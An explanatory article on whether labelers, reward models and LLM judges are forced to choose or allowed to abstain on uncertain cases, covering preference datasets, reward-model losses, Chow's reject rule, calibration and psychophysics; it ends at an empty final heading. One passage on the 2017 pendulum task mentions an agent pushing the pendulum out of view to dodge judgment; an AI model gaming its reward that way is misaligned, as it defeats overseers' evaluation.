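# Forced choice versus abstention when humans or models judge uncertain cases

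## What does it mean to force a verdict or allow an abstention?

Developers of AI systems rely on very large numbers of small judgments, such as which of two chatbot responses is better or whether a response breaks a rule. The *judge*, whoever or whatever gives the verdict, may be a *labeler* (a person who judges cases to produce training or evaluation data), a *reward model* (a model trained on earlier judgments to score responses) or an *LLM judge* (a large language model prompted or trained to grade other models' outputs). All of them meet cases they cannot settle, and the task's designer decides in advance what they may do then. In a *forced choice*, the judge must still pick one of the substantive answers. A task that permits *abstention* lets the judge decline by answering "unclear", "can't tell" or "don't know", or by skipping the case.

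In one example from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four labelers compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Response A is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. Response B is 53 words long and says the choice depends on personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate how labelers disagree about length, and a careful labeler could easily find it hard to choose. The long response helps someone who has no idea where to start and the short one suits someone who wanted a quick opinion, but the prompt doesn't indicate which kind of user is asking. The labeler's *response set*, all the answers they consider reasonable for the case, contains both "A" and "B".

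If the form offers only A or B, an unsure labeler has to pick one, perhaps because it was on the left, and the database records that choice just as it would a firm preference. A "tie" button only partly solves this, because a tie is itself a judgment that the two responses are about equally good. Someone who thinks A is clearly better for one reader and clearly worse for another does not believe that. A fourth button, "can't tell", lets this labeler decline honestly, but the comparison will then usually be dropped from the data.

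A graded scale lets an unsure labeler give a weak preference instead of abstaining. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two common layouts, one with five points and a tie in the middle, the other with eight points and no neutral option. On either scale, an unsure labeler will probably choose something like "slightly better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries on a five-point scale, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first answered "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had answered "slightly better". The numbers are tiny, and some of the changed answers may have moved to the middle of the scale rather than to the other side, but many of the "slightly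 better" answers look like guesses. Developers often discard the gradations anyway. Lambert notes that those who used the eight-point scale still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training a reward model.

### Four reasons for being unsure

The simplest reason to answer "tie" is that the options are nearly equal. In that case "tie" is the correct answer, and more time or a better-informed labeler would not change it.

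In other cases, a right answer exists but the labeler lacks the evidence to recognize it. HelpSteer2, a dataset in which labelers score each response from 1 to 5, includes a question about finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo *n*. One response proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is wrong because the sieve finds prime numbers. A labeler who never studied number theory would need to ask a specialist or read for an hour to learn that.

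Further reading doesn't help when the criterion itself is ambiguous. Another HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it prints a command prompt and waits for input. Which is better depends on what counts as pretending, and only the person who wrote the prompt or the designer who wrote the guidelines can say what that is.

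Finally, a case can be uncertain because reasonable people disagree about it. For example, when asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one chatbot refused and another helped enthusiastically. Each labeler may feel quite certain which response is better, so the uncertainty lies with the group, or with a labeler told to judge on behalf of users in general. Labelers have *diverging preferences* when they prefer opposite responses, and not merely by mistake. Zhang and colleagues found opposed preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after setting aside those where everyone had answered "tie" or expressed only slight preferences. They then classified the causes by hand, allowing several per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and outright errors in 14% and 24%. These shares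 are rough, because even with time and a worked-out taxonomy, it is not always clear why a case is hard. When three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, their agreement, corrected for chance, was just under 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Each source of uncertainty has a different remedy. Missing evidence requires a better-informed labeler, an ambiguous criterion requires a better guideline, and a real division of opinion requires more labelers and a record of the split. A single "unclear" button doesn't distinguish between these problems. If labelers press it on a tenth of the cases, the designer learns that something is wrong with those cases but very little about what to do. Labelers also use the button for *satisficing*, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on without doing the work the question requires. The necklace pair could be marked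 "unclear" for several reasons at once: the prompt omits the recipient's taste, "better" has no fixed meaning, and people differ in how much they like to read.

### From a verdict to a trained model

Labelers' verdicts affect more than the cases they judged. Lambert describes the standard training recipe in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then collects labelers' comparisons and fits a reward model to them, and finally uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. In the last step, the reward model scores new responses that no labeler reads, and those scores reflect how labelers handled the cases they could not settle.

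Most reward models learn from comparisons through the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one option. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The *reward margin*, the difference between the scores, is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A margin of 3 gives 95%, and a margin of 0 gives 50%. The chance depends only on the margin, so scores of 102 and 101 also give A 73%.

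The basic formula has only two outcomes, so it can't represent a judge who declines to choose, though extensions give ties a separate probability. A probability of one half can mean that the responses are equally good, that the population is evenly divided, or that labelers chose at random. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on MultiPref don't predict one half even on pairs where labelers disagree, and instead favour one response about as strongly as they do when labelers agree.

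The usual way of feeding awkward answers into this formula goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and answered in three to five seconds on average. The left and right arrow keys chose a clip, the up key meant "tie" and the down key "can't tell". The researchers stored each comparison with a pair of weights, w(A) and w(B), that add up to one. A preference puts all the weight on the chosen clip. "Equally good" splits it, half and half. If the contractor could not compare the clips, the pair never enters the database. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss

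−[w(A) log P(A over B) + w(B) log P(B over A)].

Take the scores from before, with A ahead by a margin of 1.

- If the labeler prefers A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the margin a little.
- If the labeler prefers B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the margin, pushing nearly three times as hard.
- A tie costs 0.81 and pulls the margin towards zero, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69.
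- "Can't tell" costs nothing and moves nothing, so the model keeps whatever margin it has picked up from other pairs.

A tie and an abstention can feel similar to a hesitant labeler, but they affect training differently. A tie trains the model to score the two options equally, while an abstention adds no training signal. If a labeler who is forced to choose tosses a coin, each toss pushes the margin between the scores in a random direction, but averaged over many labels the tosses pull it towards zero, just as ties would.

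Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that the human responds at random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so one wrong label can add at most about 3 to the loss.

The instructions to contractors show how carefully the response options have to be defined. In the pendulum task, two fallen pendulums make a tie, while a pendulum off the side of the screen makes a "can't tell". But if one clip shows a pendulum that is still up and the other shows none, contractors should prefer the visible one. This exception is sensible because an agent that pushed the pendulum out of view would otherwise generate pairs that are mostly dropped from the database, and the reward model would learn little to discourage the trick. For some of the robots, the instructions also name a tiebreaker (first how far the robot moves to the right, then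 how high it stands), which removes ambiguity that might otherwise lead contractors to abstain. For the Atari games, contractors read: "Try to minimize responding 'can't tell' unless you truly are confused." Even so, "can't tell" covered both clips they did not understand and clips they found hard to evaluate.

The scheme has been an influential starting point for later work, but it was a design decision. The paper's ablation experiments, which remove parts of the method one at a time, do not change the answer options, so they provide no evidence that this scheme is better than another.

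### Judgments as a measuring instrument

Developers also use judgments to compare finished models. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes. The votes become ratings much as in chess. A win raises one model's rating and lowers the other's, and a draw pulls the two ratings together. Treating draws this way assumes that a draw means equal ability. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on that assumption. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in three arena datasets, yet in the largest of them closely rated models drew hardly more often than unequal ones. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, though both figures depend on GPT-4.1's ratings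 of the questions. A draw may therefore mostly reflect the question rather than the models' relative ability.

When a judge may abstain, a single accuracy figure is not enough to evaluate it. Suppose an LLM judge gives a verdict on 80 of 100 cases and gets 72 of them right. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides, is 80%, and its *selective accuracy*, its accuracy on those cases, is 90%. If it is forced to decide the other 20 as well and gets half of them right, its accuracy over all the cases is 82%. To abstain on the right cases, a judge needs some estimate of its own reliability, ideally *calibrated confidence*, meaning that verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

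Test data without ties cannot show whether a judge would recognise a tie. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, provides 6,858 user comparisons of AI-built websites with all ties removed, so a judge tested on them never sees a pair that a user called equal.

### What recent forms offer

The answer options offered to judges vary more than the shared word "preference" suggests. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected over 40,000 comparisons for training reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) reuses MultiPref for the same purpose. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, asked people to compare responses only to check an automatic benchmark. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of unchanged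 models.

| Dataset or platform | Answers on offer | What happens to undecided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari clips (Christiano and colleagues) | A, B, tie, can't tell | Ties count half for each side; "can't tell" drops out |
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | A or B significantly or slightly better; tie | *ResponseRank* ignores ties, about 26% of the annotations it starts from |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | A or B slightly better, better or much better; neither response is valid | One "neither" vote removes the pair |
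| Chatbot Arena (Chen and colleagues) | A, B, tie, both are bad | A draw pulls the two ratings together |
| Personal-memory comparisons (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | A or B much or slightly better; about the same | The reward model uses only the 291 "much better" answers out of 821 |
| Benchmark audit (Sun and colleagues) | A, B, tie, "both bad / cannot judge" | Ties (36.5%) and "both bad / cannot judge" (8.3%) each count as half a win for both sides |

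Only the 2017 form has a button that means "can't tell" and nothing else. The closest recent equivalent, in the benchmark audit, uses the same button for uncertainty and for pairs in which both responses are wrong, even when the labeler is sure they are wrong.

Arena lets voters choose "both are bad", and the annotator guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) include a similar option, "Both Fail". Chen and colleagues model the Arena option not as an abstention but as another type of confident verdict, which voters give when even the better response falls below some private threshold of acceptability. These voters may still prefer one response, but the form does not record which. The threshold also shifts over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. The increase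 came from votes for A or B, while the share of ties stayed the same. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend.

Processing labels after they are collected can create a tie that no labeler chose. Wang and colleagues gave their labelers no neutral option, then averaged the three closest scores for each pair and rounded the result. When some labelers find A slightly better and others B, the average can round to zero, and the published dataset lists the pair as "A = B", which makes mild disagreement look like equality. The dataset omits pairs whose three closest scores lie more than two points apart, so it does not record the strongest disagreements.

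## When is it better to leave a case undecided?

A judge who may abstain still has to work out when to do it. The standard rule dates from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Count an error as a cost of 1, a correct verdict as 0 and an abstention as c. If the judge's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, while declining costs c whatever the answer is. So the judge should decide whenever 1 − p is no more than c, or in other words when

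p ≥ 1 − c.

If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making an error, the judge should answer when at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a judge who knows the probability of being right is above 80% doesn't need to find out whether it is 88% or 96%.

With two options, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so once c reaches 0.5, declining is never better than choosing that option. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) suggests a c just below that limit, such as 0.49, so that its algorithm declines only when each option's probability is between 49% and 51%. This still saves a lot of labeling, because the algorithm doesn't have to collect the labels needed to settle such close cases. It takes on the order of 10,000 labels to tell a case that labelers call "A" 51% of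 the time from one they call "A" 49% of the time.

### What declining costs

The value of c depends on what happens after the judge declines. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) relates it to the price of a new classification by another system. In a labeling project, it might reflect a second labeler's time, a specialist's fee or a delay. If nobody looks at the case again, c is the value of the missing label. If an error does $5 of damage and a specialist who is always right charges $1, c is 0.2.

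Specialists also make mistakes, and c has to include them. If using the fallback carries a penalty of f and the fallback errs with probability e, then c = f + e. With f = 0.2, a specialist who is wrong 10% of the time raises c to 0.3, and the judge should now answer when 70% sure. If the fallback is no more accurate than the judge on a given case, c is at least 1 − p, so passing the case on cannot reduce the expected loss.

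Researchers sometimes assume a fallback for undecided cases without building one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets thresholds for an LLM judge that guarantee a maximum error rate. When the judge is unsure, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still unsure, it flags the case for human review. The researchers did not implement this review and excluded the flagged cases from the automated evaluation, so the results don't show how much effort it would take to settle them.

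### A thousand cases

Suppose a judge faces 1,000 cases and is right 95% of the time on 700 of them, but only 60% of the time on the other 300. If the judge has to decide every case, the judge will make 35 errors on the 700 and 120 on the 300, for a total of 155. If the judge declines the 300, only the 35 errors remain. Coverage falls to 70%, and selective accuracy rises from 84.5% to 95%. Whether this is an improvement depends on c. The table gives the total loss under each policy, measured in errors.

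| c | Decide all 1,000 | Decline the 300 | Decline all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 155 | 41 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 155 | 65 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 155 | 155 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 185 | 500 |

Deciding every case and declining the 300 are equally good at c = 0.4, the break-even point that Chow's rule gives for a judge who is 60% sure. If c is below 0.05, it is better to decline even the cases where the judge is 95% sure. Of the 300 verdicts that the cautious judge withholds, 180 would have been right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) mention this loss of correct answers and the time it takes to handle rejected cases as reasons not to reject too freely, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*.

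The formal definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe an abstaining classifier as a pair of functions. One, f, produces a verdict on case x. The other, g, takes a value between 0 and 1, the probability that the verdict stands. Coverage is the average of g, and *risk* is the average loss on the verdicts that stand:

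coverage = E[g(x)]

risk = E[loss × g(x)] / coverage

If every error has a loss of 1, risk is one minus selective accuracy. The *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage as the judge becomes stricter. In the example, risk is 15.5% at full coverage, 11.2% at 85% coverage and 5% at 70%. Below 70% coverage the curve is flat, because the judge is equally sure of the remaining 700 cases and can't pick out the likely errors. A judge who declined 300 cases at random would also have 70% coverage, but the risk would still be about 15.5%.

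A learner may be able to guarantee zero errors only by abstaining on every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that this happens for some distributions of cases with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, even though the labels contain no noise and a perfect linear classifier exists.

A single score can hide where on the curve a judge is operating. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and right answers to 4.95%, while the second gives wrong answers to 8% and right answers to 72%. To judge which model is better at abstaining, we need to compare their error rates at the same coverage, since the second might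 also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

A designer who can't put a number on c can set a target for risk or coverage instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider three goals: the lowest total loss for a given c, the highest coverage with risk below a ceiling, and the lowest risk with coverage above a floor. They prove that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to decline the cases whose expected loss exceeds a cutoff and, where necessary, to choose at random among the cases exactly on it. With a risk ceiling of 10% in the example, the judge should decide the 700 easier cases and about 117 of the harder ones, for a coverage of about 82%. Setting that ceiling still implies a value for c, because the designer is accepting some verdicts with a 40% chance of error, just as if c were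 0.4.

### When one kind of error is worse

So far every error has cost the same. But a judge checking whether a response breaks a safety rule can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and the costs may be very different. Let q be the probability that the response breaks the rule, a the cost of a missed violation and b the cost of a false alarm. Passing the response costs qa on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q)b. Comparing each of these with c gives two thresholds:

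- Pass the response if q is at most c/a.
- Flag it if q is at least 1 − c/b.
- Decline if q lies in between.

If a is 10, b is 1 and c is 0.25, the judge should pass a response when the probability of a violation is 2.5% or less, flag it at 75% or more, and leave it undecided in between. The undecided range shrinks as c rises, and disappears when c reaches ab/(a + b), which is about 0.91 here. Once c is that high, the judge should always answer, and flag anything with more than about a 9% chance of being a violation.

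Tortorella derived thresholds of this kind for classifiers that output a score and tried them on the medical records of 768 women, some of whom had diabetes. The penalty for declining to classify a patient was always 12.5 units. When the penalty was 50 for a missed case of diabetes and 25 for a false alarm, the best policy was never to decline. When those penalties were 100 and 50, the best policy was to decline for scores between 0.20 and 0.25, and at 400 and 200 that range grew to 0.10–0.90. The classifier then declined 70% of the diabetic patients in the test set and 57% of the healthy ones. Declining that often is only sensible if a clinic can examine that many people some other way.

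Designers rarely know these costs. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested language models on passages from US court opinions. The models had to pick the holding (roughly, the legal conclusion) for which the court had cited an earlier case, or answer that none of the options fitted. Demir knew of no study comparing the harm of a wrong citation with the cost of an unnecessary review by a lawyer, and tried illustrative ratios of 1, 5 and 10. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone made wrong citations on 18.4% of the passages and caused unnecessary reviews on 3.0%. When Demir accepted its answer only if a much cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. On these figures, the extra check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least 1.1 times as costly as an unnecessary review, which seems a low bar. At a ratio of 10, the best policy for most pairs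 of models sent more than half of the passages to a person. However, Demir counts a review as a correct outcome when none of the listed holdings was right. Chow's rule would assign a cost to that review too, so the calculation somewhat understates the cost of caution.

### When the judge's confidence is wrong

Chow's rule also needs a good estimate of p. In the thousand-case example with c = 0.2, a judge with *calibrated confidence* declines the 300 harder cases, for a total loss of 95. A judge who wrongly feels 90% sure of those cases answers them all, for a total loss of 155. Confidence can be even further from accuracy than in this example. In Demir's tests, the confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small model, differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average before it was trained for the task.

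A designer can sometimes correct for a judge's overconfidence. If the judge still reports lower confidence on harder cases than on easier ones, the designer can use a set of checked cases to raise the cutoff until it separates the two groups. Franc and colleagues show that a score that ranks the cases correctly is enough to construct the best strategy. If the judge reports the same confidence for both groups, no cutoff will separate them.

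A judge may also be overconfident about one answer, such as "flag", and underconfident about another, such as "pass". Fumera and colleagues show that there may then be no single confidence threshold that is optimal, and propose a separate one for each answer. In their test on images of farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's single-threshold rule at the same rejection rates. But they tuned both rules on the test data, which favours the rule with more thresholds.

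### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. *Ambiguity rejection* applies when the model can't determine the right answer from the information it has, either because similar-looking cases have different answers or because the model is too simple for the task. More training data of the same kind doesn't fix this. *Novelty rejection* applies when a case is too different from the training data. Of the earlier examples, the necklace pair is ambiguous for almost any labeler, while the number theory question is merely unfamiliar to some.

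A confidence threshold works best on ambiguous cases, where a reasonable judge would put the probability p close to one half. On unfamiliar cases, the estimate of p is unreliable, and a model may be confident but wrong. Demir cites an audit of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. In that audit, Jev's confidence could stay high even when the input contained no information relevant to the answer. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that checks for novelty by comparing each case with the training data before the model makes a prediction.

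The distinction also affects what declining is worth. A specialist can settle the number theory question, so e is small and c is low. On the necklace pair, the specialist is as torn as the labeler. That makes c at least as high as the expected cost of guessing, and by Chow's rule the labeler might as well answer. So the cases on which a judge feels most torn may be the ones where passing them on helps least. (This reads p as the chance that a given user would agree with the verdict, because the necklace pair has no right answer in any stronger sense.)

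Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) write in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that LLM judges typically abstain because the material lacks evidence, while human annotators typically abstain because the criterion is ambiguous. The paper offers no measurements for this, but if it is right, a "cannot assess" button needs a different fallback for each kind of judge.

### Deciding now, choosing the threshold later

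A third design, which is probably the best argument for forcing, asks for a verdict on every case together with the judge's confidence in it. Users of the same data differ in how much errors and missing verdicts matter to them, and this can change over time. If confidence is recorded, each user can choose a threshold later. If judges can abstain instead, they apply their own private thresholds as they judge. Suppose two labelers are both 70% sure that response A is better, but one answers "A" and the other presses "can't tell". The database then records different answers from two people who differed only in caution. Later users can discard verdicts they consider too uncertain, but they can't recover the verdict that the second labeler never gave.

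Rao and Callison-Burch call the verdict that an abstaining judge would have given if forced to choose a latent verdict. Researchers commonly exclude abstentions and report accuracy on the remaining cases. That figure matches accuracy over all cases only under strong assumptions, such as that abstentions are unrelated to whether the latent verdict would have been right. A forced choice avoids this problem by recording the latent verdict.

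Private standards are also hard to shift, at least in language models. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, among them the since-superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would cost up to 100 times what a right one earned. At that penalty a model should answer only when 99% sure, yet the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. (Payments and training rewards can do more than a warning.)

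Retraining does not always move the standard for answering either. The training method TruthRL gives a model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value r for abstaining. The model maximizes its expected reward by answering when its probability of being right is at least (1 + r)/2, so raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 should move its threshold from 25% to 75%. But when Zhang and colleagues trained versions with r at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

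Their alternative is to train a model only for accuracy, let it answer every question, and then withhold the answers with low confidence. One model can then operate anywhere on the risk–coverage curve. At equal coverage, this method's error rate across three models averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's. It was 5 points lower on one model, built for step-by-step reasoning, but 0.3 points higher on the other two. The evidence that the method is more flexible is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduces errors.

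The results also depend on how one measures confidence. Zhang and colleagues withheld the same share of answers as TruthRL, first using the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Only 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they instead sampled several answers and checked whether these agreed in meaning, the figure rose to 85%, about the same as for TruthRL. The lower error rates above come from a third measure, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations for answers already marked right or wrong. This can't be done for human labelers, whose confidence has to be measured from a rating or from repeated judgments. Mohamadi and colleagues used a model's stated confidence on mathematics problems and got the opposite result. Models trained to abstain scored higher than the thresholded one whenever errors carried a penalty.

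These experiments concern models answering questions rather than judging. For LLM judges, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports how well a panel predicted the winners of A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. The researchers recorded every vote, then tried several minimum margins between the two sides for accepting the panel's verdict. Agreement with the actual results, corrected for chance, was 0.14 over all cases and 0.29 on the 49% where the margin was at least 0.6. It was 0.27 on the 25% where the panel was unanimous, so requiring unanimity roughly halved the number of cases decided without improving agreement. These estimates are very uncertain (0.11 to 0.47 for the 0.6 margin), and anyone who tries several thresholds on the same data may pick one that did well by luck. Demir reduced this risk by choosing thresholds on 30% of the cases and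 reporting results on the other 70%.

A confidence rating has the same gap as an "unclear" button, in that it does not record why the judge was unsure.

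## How much information is in a forced guess, and how much in a refusal?

Chow's rule treats every verdict as a decision that someone will act on. But developers mostly use labels in bulk, and a verdict too uncertain to act on by itself may still add information to the whole set. How much it adds depends on how often the judge is right.

Information theory measures this in *bits*. One bit is what we learn from a fully reliable answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the judge is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, each verdict supplies

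1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits.

| Judge's accuracy | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.71 |

When a judge's accuracy is near 50%, the information in each verdict grows with the square of the judge's edge over chance, so a judge who is right 60% of the time supplies about four times as much as one who is right 55% of the time. A verdict from a judge who is right 95% of the time carries about as much information as 25 verdicts from one who is right 60% of the time.

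Weak verdicts add up if the judges make their errors independently. Suppose 25 people compare the same two responses, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority then picks it about 85% of the time. Together, the 25 guesses supply about half a bit of information about which response is better. This is less than the sum of what each guess supplies alone, because the guesses partly repeat one another. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, it takes about 65 people.

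A bias that the judges share does not average out. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs the worse response is longer and looks more thorough, so each judge picks the better one only 40% of the time, while on the other pairs each judge is right 65% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority vote of 25 judges is right on only 78% of the pairs, and adding more judges raises this to only about 80%, because on the misleading pairs the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

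If a judge is equally likely to refuse whichever answer is correct, a refusal supplies no information about the answer. It can still be useful, because it keeps the analyst from mistaking a weak verdict for a strong one. In the earlier example, a judge is right on 95% of 700 cases and 60% of 300 harder ones. Suppose the analyst can't otherwise tell which cases are hard. If the judge decides every case and nobody records confidence, the analyst can only treat each verdict as 84.5% reliable, and the 1,000 verdicts supply about 378 bits. If the judge declines the 300 harder cases, the remaining 700 verdicts supply about 500 bits, over 120 more. If the judge instead answers every case and marks the 300 as uncertain, the analyst also gets the roughly 9 bits in those guesses.

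This calculation favours a "can't tell" button over an unmarked forced choice, but it assumes that the judge presses the button on all 300 harder cases and no others.

### Why psychophysics chose forced choice

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, has long faced this problem. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, and most early researchers after him let people answer that two stimuli seemed equal. But people differ in how sure they must be before they report anything.

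Suppose a person compares two weights, and their impression of which is heavier on each trial is a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, where positive numbers favour the right answer. A bold person names a weight whenever the number is above 0.5 or below −0.5, a cautious person does so only when it is above 1.5 or below −1.5, and both otherwise say "equal". The bold person gives the right answer on 50% of trials and the cautious one on 16%, so the bold person seems to perceive weight much better. But if they have to choose every time, both are right on 69% of trials. Survey researchers have a similar problem with "don't know" answers. Signal detection theory, which separates how well people perceive something from how readily they report it, made this distinction central to the field, and the "equal" option fell out of use.

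Guesses are also often better than chance when people report perceiving nothing. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, Peirce and Jastrow (1885) tested the theory that there is a smallest perceptible difference, below which people should be right only half the time. They used themselves as subjects. While one man felt a weight pressing on his finger, the other either added a small weight and then removed it, or removed a small weight and then put it back. A shuffled pack of cards determined the order, and the subject had to say which it was. He also rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

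| Subject and weights added | Trials | Share at zero confidence | Right at zero confidence | Share of the information in those guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce; 15, 30 and 60 g | 1,125 | 63% | 62% | 14% |
| Jastrow; 15, 30 and 60 g | 1,975 | 57% | 70% | 25% |
| Jastrow; 5, 10 and 20 g | 1,675 | 93% | 67% | 72% |

The last column applies the formula above to the accuracy at each level of confidence. If Peirce had been able to answer "can't tell" whenever he felt no confidence, the experiment would have lost most of his answers but only about a seventh of the information, because his confident answers were much more accurate (82% right at level 1, 90% at level 2 and 97% at level 3). The harder the cases, the more a dataset depends on guesses. With the lighter weights, the same option would have removed nearly three quarters of the information in Jastrow's answers.

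Jastrow's standard for feeling confident also shifted. When he moved from the heavier set of weights to the lighter one, his judgments became more accurate for differences of a given size, but his confidence fell sharply. Peirce and Jastrow thought this happened because the sensation of the 60-gram weight was no longer fresh in his memory. Similarly, a labeler might press "can't tell" on a pair in one batch but make a choice on the same pair in another, depending on what else the batch contains.

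The experiment has some weaknesses besides having only two subjects. Peirce and Jastrow noticed that Jastrow had unconsciously counted how many trials of each kind had come up in a set and answered accordingly. Each set of 25 had 12 trials of one kind and 13 of the other, so the habit may have improved his guesses a little. It is also unclear how far the result carries over to matters of taste. A faint impression of weight has a physical fact behind it, but when a labeler is torn between two answers about a necklace, there may be no such fact.

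### The case for recording "undecided"

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) argues for bringing back "undecided" as a third answer, because forced choice mixes real judgments with guesses and people don't guess evenly. Suppose someone picks the first of two identical stimuli 60% of the time. They may never be undecided but need slightly more evidence to pick the second stimulus, or they may often be undecided and favour the first key when they guess. Forced-choice data can fit both explanations almost equally well, and the researcher then can't separate what the person perceives from how the person responds. An "undecided" key shows how often the person would otherwise have guessed.

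García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 observers who each completed 880 trials. For the same number of trials, estimates of the observers' perceptual thresholds were more accurate when the observers could answer "undecided" than when they had to choose.

However, the simulation assumes that an undecided observer's guess is unrelated to the stimuli, whereas Peirce and Jastrow were right 62–70% of the time in what looks like the same state. The simulated observers were also undecided on between 84% and more than 99% of trials with identical stimuli, depending on the observer. Both assumptions favour the third key, because under forced choice the simulated observers must guess often and their guesses carry no information about the stimuli.

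There is also some doubt about whether people have a distinct undecided state. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (2019) compares the indecision model with a simpler one, from signal detection theory, that has no undecided range. The simpler model did better on 18 of 19 groups of trials in which people's decisions were biased, by a measure that penalizes extra parameters. But the tasks allowed only two answers, and if García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana are right that such data can barely distinguish the two models, the penalty alone would tend to favour the simpler one. A better test would give people the third key only some of the time.

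### Do slight preferences hold up?

People's guesses about which chatbot response is better usually can't be checked against a physical fact, but researchers can check whether people make the same choice again. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same response in 68% of the 75 comparisons. Based on the counts given earlier, the rate was 74% for "much better" and 59% for "slightly better".

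Answers that agree only 59% of the time still carry information, because two noisy answers disagree more often than either one is wrong. If a person has a stable preference and each answer misses it independently and equally often, 59% agreement on slight preferences means that each answer is right about 71% of the time, and 74% agreement on strong ones means about 85%. By this estimate, a slight preference carries about a third as much information as a strong one. The researchers left 382 slight preferences out of their reward model, and these may have held around 30% of the information in all the preferences they had collected.

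The sample is far too small to support a firm conclusion either way. The gap between the two rates is about 1.4 standard errors, and if slight and strong preferences were equally stable, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six. The true rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 74%. Even these figures understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 75 comparisons as independent when they come from ten people. Self-agreement is also different from accuracy, since someone who always picked the longer response would agree with themselves every time.

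### What a learner can infer from refusals

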